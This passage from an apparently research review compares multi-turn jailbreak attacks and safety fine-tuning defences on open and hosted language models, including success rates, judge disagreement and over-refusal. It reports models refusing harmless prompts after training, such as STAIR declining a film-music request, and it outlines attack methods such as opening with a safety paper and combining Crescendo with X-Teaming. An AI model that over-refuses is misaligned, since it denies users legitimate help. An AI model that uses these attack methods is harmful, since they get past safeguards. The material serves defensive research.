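Training the attacker against the model it would be tested on nearly doubled the ASR. The difference would probably be smaller for a defended Qwen2.5-7B, which shares most of its behaviour with the original, but an attacker trained against the SafeMTData version would still likely exceed 28.30%. It would not take long to train either, since a variant of the attacker without one of its penalties took about four hours to train against Qwen2.5-7B.

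### The same attack with a different paper

Hung and colleagues tested a much smaller change. In their attack, the attacker opens with a real AI safety paper, discusses it harmlessly for two turns, and then works the harmful goal into the discussion. The researchers attacked Qwen3-8B this way with three papers and turned the results into about 900 safe conversations. They fine-tuned two models on these conversations and repeated the attack with two new papers.

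| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83% | 74% |

Most attacks in this test still succeeded, even though the attack was the same, the goals came from the same list, and only the papers were new. The nine-point drop on Llama could easily be chance, since there were only 50 goals for each of the two papers. The larger drop on Qwen is consistent with the earlier finding that models learn more from their own replies than from another model's.

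The training replies may be part of the problem. Before training, another model rewrote harmful passages in the conversations. It was told to make the wording less direct while preserving as much of the original meaning as possible, and to redact only where necessary. Some replies labelled safe may therefore have kept much of the harmful content. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is incomplete and suggest that more data would help, though improving the replies might be more effective.

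The 66% ASR is also hard to interpret because the attacker gets many attempts at each goal. In the standard configuration, the attacker can hold six conversations per goal, with two attack turns in each and eight wordings of each attack message, for a total of up to 96 messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 62% of goals. Real attempts are not independent, but a model that refuses nearly every message could still have an ASR of 66%.

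### Replayed scripts and human-written attacks

Ma and colleagues tested ShallowDefend on five sets of stored attacks. The AdvBench set combines attack methods from the training data with goals held out of training, and the HarmBench set combines the same methods with goals from another benchmark. MultiBreak and CoSafe contain unseen machine-written attacks, and MHJ contains attacks written by people. The table gives the share of replies that gpt-5-mini judged safe, both for the version trained with the rule-based reward and for the version trained with the classifier's reward.

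| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Rule | Classifier | Qwen3-8B, original | Rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 54.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 49.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% |
| HarmBench | 62.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 52.5% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| MultiBreak | 59.8% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 23.8% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| CoSafe | 84.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| MHJ | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 22.3% | 75.2% | 63.1% |

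The share of safe replies barely changed when the attacks had different goals, or when they were the machine-written attacks in MultiBreak. It fell to between 58.5% and 75.2% on the human-written attacks. The other defences in the comparison were also less effective against human-written attacks. Llama with X-Boundary gave safe replies to 97.9% of the AdvBench attacks but only 52.0% of the human-written ones.

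Training on machine-written attacks also helped against human ones, since every ShallowDefend version did far better on MHJ than its original model. But success on a new generator's dialogues is evidently a poor guide to success against people. This could be because MHJ conversations run to as many as 34 turns, while ShallowDefend trained on at most seven, or because MHJ's writers used a different mix of tactics. The models may also have learned to recognise machine-written prose, as suggested earlier. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

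On MHJ, the rule-based version's lead over MTSA on Qwen3-8B was also inconclusive. The rule-based version gave 75.2% safe replies and MTSA gave 70.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

#### What a script cannot do

In all five tests, the attacker's messages were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would read a refusal and try something else. If the defended model refuses at turn 3, the script still sends its prepared turn 4 message. That message may refer to an answer the model never gave, and the refusal stays in the conversation, where it could encourage further refusals.

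Replay therefore probably makes a defended model look safer than it would be if the same attackers were live. In Rahman and colleagues' retry test, described earlier, allowing one rewrite raised X-Teaming's ASR from 70.7% to 92.7%, which suggests how large the effect can be.

The human-written attacks have the same problem. Their writers were responding to other models' defences, and the fixed messages can't adapt to ShallowDefend's. The MHJ results therefore show how the model handles human writing and tactics, but not how well it would resist a person who was trying to get past it. Ma and colleagues state that their threat model covers only replayed scripts and describe adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

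Scripts take few resources to run, and every model gets the same user messages, so a difference between two models can't come from a lucky attacker. A sensible procedure would use scripts to compare many versions of a model during development, then run live attacks on the best few.

### How budgets and judges change the ranking

In the MT-JailBench results cited at the start, a smaller budget or a stricter judge lowered the ASR of some attacks much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues imposed both at once, the ranking of their five attacks changed. They tested undefended models, but their findings apply equally to tests of defences.

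In the table, "original conditions" means each attack's own budget and judge. "Fixed conditions" means that attacks have the smaller budget, which also limits retries to three per turn, and that all three judges must agree. The target is Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original conditions | Fixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FITD | 93.1% (1st) | 22.6% (4th) |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% (2nd) | 34.6% (3rd) |
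| X-Teaming | 76.6% (3rd) | 39.0% (2nd) |
| Crescendo | 61.0% (4th) | 45.9% (1st) |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% (5th) | 18.9% (5th) |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first, and FITD fell from first to fourth. X-Teaming, which restarts with new plans, and ActorBreaker, which switches to new actors, lost the most from the smaller budget alone. FITD lost little from it (93.1% to 88.7%), so its fall came almost entirely from the stricter judging.

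The number of attempts allowed per goal can also reverse a comparison between defences. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt, whatever the goal, while model B always fails on 30% of goals and never on the rest. With one attempt per goal, A looks better because its ASR is 10% and B's is 30%. With ten attempts, A's ASR rises to about 65% and B's stays at 30%. Both rankings are correct, but the one-attempt ranking is relevant to a casual user and the ten-attempt ranking to a persistent attacker.

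Fixed conditions also let researchers test parts of an attack separately. How the messages were written had the largest effect on success. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's retries and control of the conversation, the hybrid beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. An attacker can therefore build a new method quite easily from known parts. An obvious next experiment is to test whether a model trained on both Crescendo and X-Teaming would resist the hybrid.

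#### Why judges disagree

Replies in a multi-turn attack often fall somewhere between a clear refusal and a full answer. The target model may refuse the last request after giving useful information earlier, or cover only part of the harmful goal. Zhang and colleagues explain that judges differ on where to draw the lines between failure, partial progress and success.

The choice of judge affects even the finding that human attacks are hardest. For the rule-based version of ShallowDefend on Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues report these shares of safe replies from six judges:

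| Judge | CoSafe | MHJ |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 98.4% | 58.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.1% | 69.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.1% | 69.6% |
| HarmBench-13B | 93.6% | 73.0% |

Five of the judges rate the model less safe on MHJ than on CoSafe, but StrongREJECT rates it about equally safe on both. StrongREJECT also scores the model 26 points lower on CoSafe than Llama Guard does. Since both judges scored the same replies, their verdicts must differ on at least a quarter of them.

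Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hung and colleagues compared three model judges with human raters on 20 attacks per target. For replies from GPT-5, the ASR was 85% to 95% according to the model judges and 65% according to the human raters. On three other targets, every model judge's figure was also at or above the human one. If the model judges share a bias, requiring all of them to agree removes only part of it.

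Hung and colleagues try to correct for this by extracting the harmful claims from each reply before scoring them. On the GPT-5 sample, this lowered one judge's ASR from 90% to 70%, much closer to the human figure. But they warn that a claim can look more harmful out of context, which would inflate the ASR in other cases. The sample had only 20 attacks per target, so the correction needs more testing.

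### Larger and hosted models

Nearly all these results come from open models with about 8 billion parameters. The main exceptions are Llama-3-70B trained with MUSE-D and the larger models trained with Red Queen Guard, which only the teams that fine-tuned them have tested.

Attacks on hosted models give some idea of how large commercial systems handle unfamiliar methods. Hung and colleagues tested four such models, all of them since superseded:

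| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 22% | 23% | 11% | 79% |
| FITD | 54% | 48% | 24% | 96% |
| X-Teaming | 59% | 18% | 22% | 94% |
| Hung and colleagues' own | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the three published attacks fairly well but did not resist the new one at all. This resembles the uneven transfer seen in the small models. However, the attacks had different budgets, and judging by the human ratings, the highest figures are probably somewhat inflated.

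It is harder to say what these results imply about training because, as Zhang and colleagues caution, tests of hosted models measure the whole system. They cite developers' documents that describe safety classifiers and monitoring for GPT-5 and prompt filtering for Gemini 3 Pro. In early experiments by Hung and colleagues, some research papers triggered input classifiers on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models, and the systems returned empty replies before the input reached the language model.

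Neither OpenAI's safe-completions paper nor *GPT-Red* isolates the effect of multi-turn training data. To measure that effect at this scale, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the data, turn off the external filters, and publish the success rate of live attacks on both versions.

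## Effects on helpfulness and on single-request safety

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a low ASR is useful only if the model still answers ordinary users. Fine-tuning on attack dialogues can increase over-refusal, weaken the model's reasoning or conversational ability, and make it easier to attack with a single request, and a defence that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

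### How researchers count refusals

XSTest tests whether a model wrongly refuses safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. It has 250 prompts, all written by hand. XSB tests for the same error with newer prompts, and Ma and colleagues use 340 of them. PHTest is a larger set of machine-written prompts. Miah and colleagues use 2,077 of its harmless prompts.

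XSTest and PHTest contain only single messages, so a model could pass both and still refuse an honest user at turn 5 of a sensitive conversation. Training on attack dialogues seems most likely to cause mistaken refusals in such conversations.

The two teams also score the answers differently. Ma and colleagues report the share of safe prompts that the model refuses, while Miah and colleagues report the share it answers in full, so a partial answer counts against the model. STAIR, the reasoning defence trained on single requests, refuses 49% of the PHTest prompts and fully answers 44.1%, so the choice of measure affects how the remaining 7% or so are counted.

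### Two defences built on the same model

ShallowDefend and TRACE both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and have the model write a judgement before it replies, but they affect over-refusal very differently.

Training with ShallowDefend's rule-based reward raised refusals from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest (25 to 51 prompts) and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB (102 to 185). The system prompt did not cause these increases, since the untrained model refused only 8.0% and 33.8% with the same prompt. Ma and colleagues describe the increase as modest but acknowledge that it is well outside the margin of error. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals because XSB's prompts are meant to provoke them, but refusing more than half of those prompts is still a serious fault.

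TRACE's share of full answers barely changed, going from 92.8% to 93.6% on XSTest (two more prompts) and from 93.2% to 93.0% on PHTest.

The untrained model also scores slightly differently in the two papers. Ma and colleagues count 25 refusals on XSTest, while Miah and colleagues find only 18 prompts without a full answer, even though their measure is stricter. Different judges or sampling settings could explain this seven-prompt difference, but they could hardly explain the difference after training, when ShallowDefend refused 51 prompts and TRACE failed to answer 16 in full.

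### Sensitive but harmless training data

The most obvious explanation is the harmless half of the training data. ShallowDefend used everyday UltraChat conversations for this half. A model can tell these from attacks by topic alone, so it may learn to refuse whenever a topic sounds risky. TRACE also trained on its 600 sensitive but benign dialogues, built from OR-Bench questions, where refusing based on topic would be wrong.

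Miah and colleagues also tested other defences on the same model. The last two columns show the share of prompts that the model answered in full.

| Defence | Harmless training data | PHTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| X-Guard | 10,000 general examples, with 20,000 attack dialogues | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Red Queen Guard | None | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| STAIR | 25,000 general examples out of 50,000 | 44.1% | 62.0% |
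| TRACE, SFT only | Ordinary conversations | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| TRACE, SFT and RL | Ordinary and sensitive conversations | 93.0% | 93.6% |

Red Queen Guard's result supports the earlier suspicion that it had partly just become more likely to refuse. The preferred reply in every one of its training pairs declines a harmful plan.

STAIR over-refused the most, although half of its data was general and none was multi-turn attacks. Over-refusal can therefore arise without training on conversations, even when much of the data is ordinary. In one example, a composer asks for a one-minute theme for an erotic film. STAIR refuses because of the genre, while TRACE suggests a key, a tempo and a chord progression.

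The table only partly supports the idea that sensitive dialogues account for TRACE's results. After the SFT stage, which apparently used only attacks and ordinary conversations, the model already answered 94.4% of XSTest in full, so the sensitive dialogues can't explain that score. On PHTest, however, the SFT stage reduced full answers to 85.8%, and the RL stage, which included the sensitive dialogues, brought them back to 93.0%, a recovery of about 150 prompts and far more than chance would produce.

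However, the RL stage changed the data and also added the penalty for refusing harmless requests. The variant described earlier changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The style of the data may also have helped, since OR-Bench and PHTest are both machine-written, and the X-Boundary experiments suggested that such data helps less on hand-written prompts.

TRACE's system prompt is another possible cause. It includes a warning that over-refusal is as serious a failure as harmful compliance, and an instruction not to water down an answer because the topic is sensitive. ShallowDefend's prompt includes an instruction to help fully if the user's intent is benign, but no such warning. Miah and colleagues' comparison does not include an untrained model with TRACE's prompt, so how much the prompt contributed is unknown.

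Sensitive dialogues are still a reasonable remedy. A developer could test them properly by replacing part of ShallowDefend's UltraChat data with such dialogues and leaving the prompt, reward and attacks unchanged.

### Why more ordinary chat helps so little

Ma and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful to harmless dialogues on the Llama model. A larger share of attacks made the model more robust to human-written attacks but made over-refusal and answer quality much worse. A larger share of ordinary chat reduced over-refusal only slightly. Resistance to automated attacks was near its maximum at every ratio, and the researchers kept the two in equal shares.

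Extra chat data probably has a weak effect because ShallowDefend gets no training signal from a group of 16 replies that all receive the same reward. If the model complies with everyday requests 99.9% of the time, all 16 replies comply in 98% of groups, so doubling the number of groups adds almost no signal. If it wrongly refuses a sensitive request 20% of the time, all 16 replies are correct in only 3% of groups. A small number of borderline requests could therefore teach the model more than thousands of easy ones.

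Supervised fine-tuning works differently, because even an easy example contributes to the loss. Ordinary data can then help preserve the model's general behaviour, so the ratio of attack dialogues to ordinary data may matter more. For the X-Guard figures, Miah and colleagues used two attack dialogues for every ordinary example, but the original recipe may have used the reverse ratio, as noted earlier. If so, the original had four times as much ordinary data per attack dialogue, and its over-refusal may have been lower than the table suggests.

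### Over-refusal under different training methods

The baselines in the ShallowDefend comparison were trained on the same pool of dialogues. The table gives the share of safe prompts that each version refused. The margins of error are about ±3 to 6 percentage points.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, XSB | Qwen3-8B, XSTest | Qwen3-8B, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
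| SFT | 14.0% | 45.6% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 10.4% | 34.4% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| MTSA | 10.8% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| MUSE-D | 8.4% | 33.2% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 16.8% | 50.3% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 20.4% | 54.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| ShallowDefend, classifier | 21.6% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D appear to reduce helpfulness only slightly on Llama, but they were also the least effective at stopping attacks there. On Qwen, where the researchers used stronger settings for these methods, all three sharply increased refusals.

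Over-refusal does not rise in proportion to safety, however. On Qwen, SFT and MUSE-D refused exactly the same share of XSB, but MUSE-D made the model far safer in the attack tests than SFT did. This is a reason not to treat a rise in over-refusal as a sign that a defence is working.

ShallowDefend's prompt has a larger effect on Qwen than on Llama. On Qwen, the prompt without any training raised refusals on XSB from 15.6% to 37.9%, more than half of the total increase. Allowing a safe redirection as a third option does not reliably reduce refusals either. The classifier version, which allows it, refused fewer XSTest prompts than the rule-based version on Qwen but about as many on Llama.

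Ma and colleagues also plot safety against a helpfulness score that averages XSTest and conversation quality scores, and conclude that their models offer a favourable trade-off. The helpfulness score excludes XSB, where the rule-based version refused more often than any other method on both models.

### Capability and conversation quality

Refusal tests don't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. MT-Bench is one way to do that. A judge model rates replies in short conversations from 1 to 10. (Ma and colleagues cite a later test, MT-Bench-101, but their 160 scores fit the original MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn conversations.)

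The original Llama model scored 6.20. The rule-based version of ShallowDefend scored 5.86, a drop within the margin of error of about 0.4. The classifier version scored 5.21, a drop larger than that margin. SFT scored 5.67 and DPO scored 6.26.

The Qwen scores are harder to interpret. The original model scored 6.08, and adding ShallowDefend's prompt without training raised this to 7.33. It is unclear why a safety prompt would improve ordinary conversation by more than a point. Perhaps something other than answer quality lowered the original score, such as how the test handled Qwen's written reasoning. The rule-based version scored 7.36 after training, so training did no visible harm.

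ShallowDefend's rule-based reward does not favour a good answer over a poor one. Miah and colleagues found that this kind of gap can matter, because without a correction for length their model drifted towards short replies with little content, which avoided any risk of a harm penalty. They therefore multiply the reward for a helpful answer by a factor between 0.7 and 1, depending on its length relative to a reference answer. An answer half as long as the reference receives roughly 85% of the reward.

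Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed less. Every method in the ShallowDefend comparison averaged within 1.4 points of its original model across six benchmarks. This is limited evidence that the models remained helpful, because the researchers ran the tests as plain text completion, without the chat format or the system prompt. The untrained models therefore have identical scores, to two decimal places, with and without ShallowDefend's prompt. The tests can detect damage to a model's underlying knowledge, but not whether it has become too cautious to use that knowledge as an assistant.

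TRACE lost between 0.3 and 1.9 points on four of five benchmarks and gained 6.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The gain was already present after SFT. Training the model to write structured assessments may have helped it on those tasks, though the paper doesn't test this.

Ren and colleagues report a trade-off between helpfulness and safety after fine-tuning on SafeMTData, and suggest that a reward model with finer scores at each turn might ease it. In *Not All Turns Matter*, SafeMTData training left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, practically unchanged at 73.5%, but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86.5% to 81.0%. Every other defence in that comparison also lowered GSM8K accuracy, by two to four points.

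A change in how the model writes has more room to cause errors on GSM8K, which requires a worked solution, than on MMLU, which only requires choosing an option. But GSM8K accuracy does not always fall: in the ShallowDefend comparison, it rose from 69.6% to 72.1% on Llama with the rule-based reward.

### Single requests after training on conversations

In *Not All Turns Matter*, most defences that helped a model resist five-turn attacks also helped it resist single harmful messages, but SafeMTData did not. The table gives the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B for three sets of single prompts: "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks written by people, and the disguised ("adversarial") and plain harmful requests from the WildGuard test set.

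| Training data | Do Anything Now | WildGuard, adversarial | WildGuard, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.33% | 36.39% | 3.88% |
| SafeMTData | 12.67% | 41.84% | 8.98% |
| MUSE-D | 14.00% | 13.35% | 0.24% |
| The study's own data | 8.33% | 7.72% | 0.00% |

SafeMTData training cut the ASR of the human-written jailbreaks by more than half but raised the other two rates. The rise on plain requests is more troubling. The percentages are consistent with a set of 412 prompts and an increase from 16 to 37 harmful replies, which would rarely happen by chance. The 5.5-point rise on adversarial prompts is less certain because that set seems to contain only 337 prompts.

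TRACE's single-request result points the other way. Miah and colleagues attacked it with AutoDAN-Turbo, which invents and reuses jailbreak strategies of its own.

| Model | ASR, 3 attempts | ASR, 5 attempts | ASR, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TRACE | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

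The improvement is large on both models, but an attacker could make more than ten attempts. On Llama, the ASR after three attempts is 11.7%. If attempts are independent, this implies a success rate of about 4% per attempt and an ASR of 34% after ten. The measured ASR after ten attempts is slightly higher, so there is no sign that the attack was running out of achievable goals.

AutoDAN-Turbo also tests something different from plain harmful requests. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData made Qwen2.5-7B better at resisting one kind of jailbreak but worse at refusing undisguised requests, so a good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on the other. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence about ShallowDefend on plain requests. They sampled 12 replies to each of 104 direct harmful requests, and for every version they tested, at most 9% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

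### Forgetting, and what the training mix leaves out

Forgetting is one explanation for the SafeMTData result. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and if the new data contains no plain harmful requests, nothing in the loss stops the model from getting worse at refusing them. Ma and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning overcame refusals by altering the first few tokens of a reply, so a fairly small change may be enough to make the model stop refusing.

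The layout of the dialogues could add to the problem. A SafeMTData conversation opens with an innocent question and normally a helpful answer, and the refusal comes later. Combining these conversations with ordinary instruction data, which also consists of helpful answers, gives the model many examples of answering the first message and very few of refusing it. A plain harmful request is always a first message. This can't be the full explanation, because the model became better at refusing "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are also first messages. However, those prompts are long and full of framing, which may make them look more like the late stages of an attack.

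The MUSE-D row fits an explanation based on missing data. Many of MUSE-D's training pairs end with the original harmful question stated openly, and its ASR on plain requests fell almost to zero. But MUSE-D also uses DPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, whereas Ren and colleagues used SafeMTData for SFT, which has no such penalty. *Not All Turns Matter* doesn't vary the data and the objective separately, so forgetting remains a plausible conjecture.

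Adding single harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data should help if either explanation is right. But the added refusals can again teach the model to refuse safe prompts that sound similar, as happened with HARM's single-question data. The training data would also need harmless requests that resemble the added ones, both as single messages and in long conversations.
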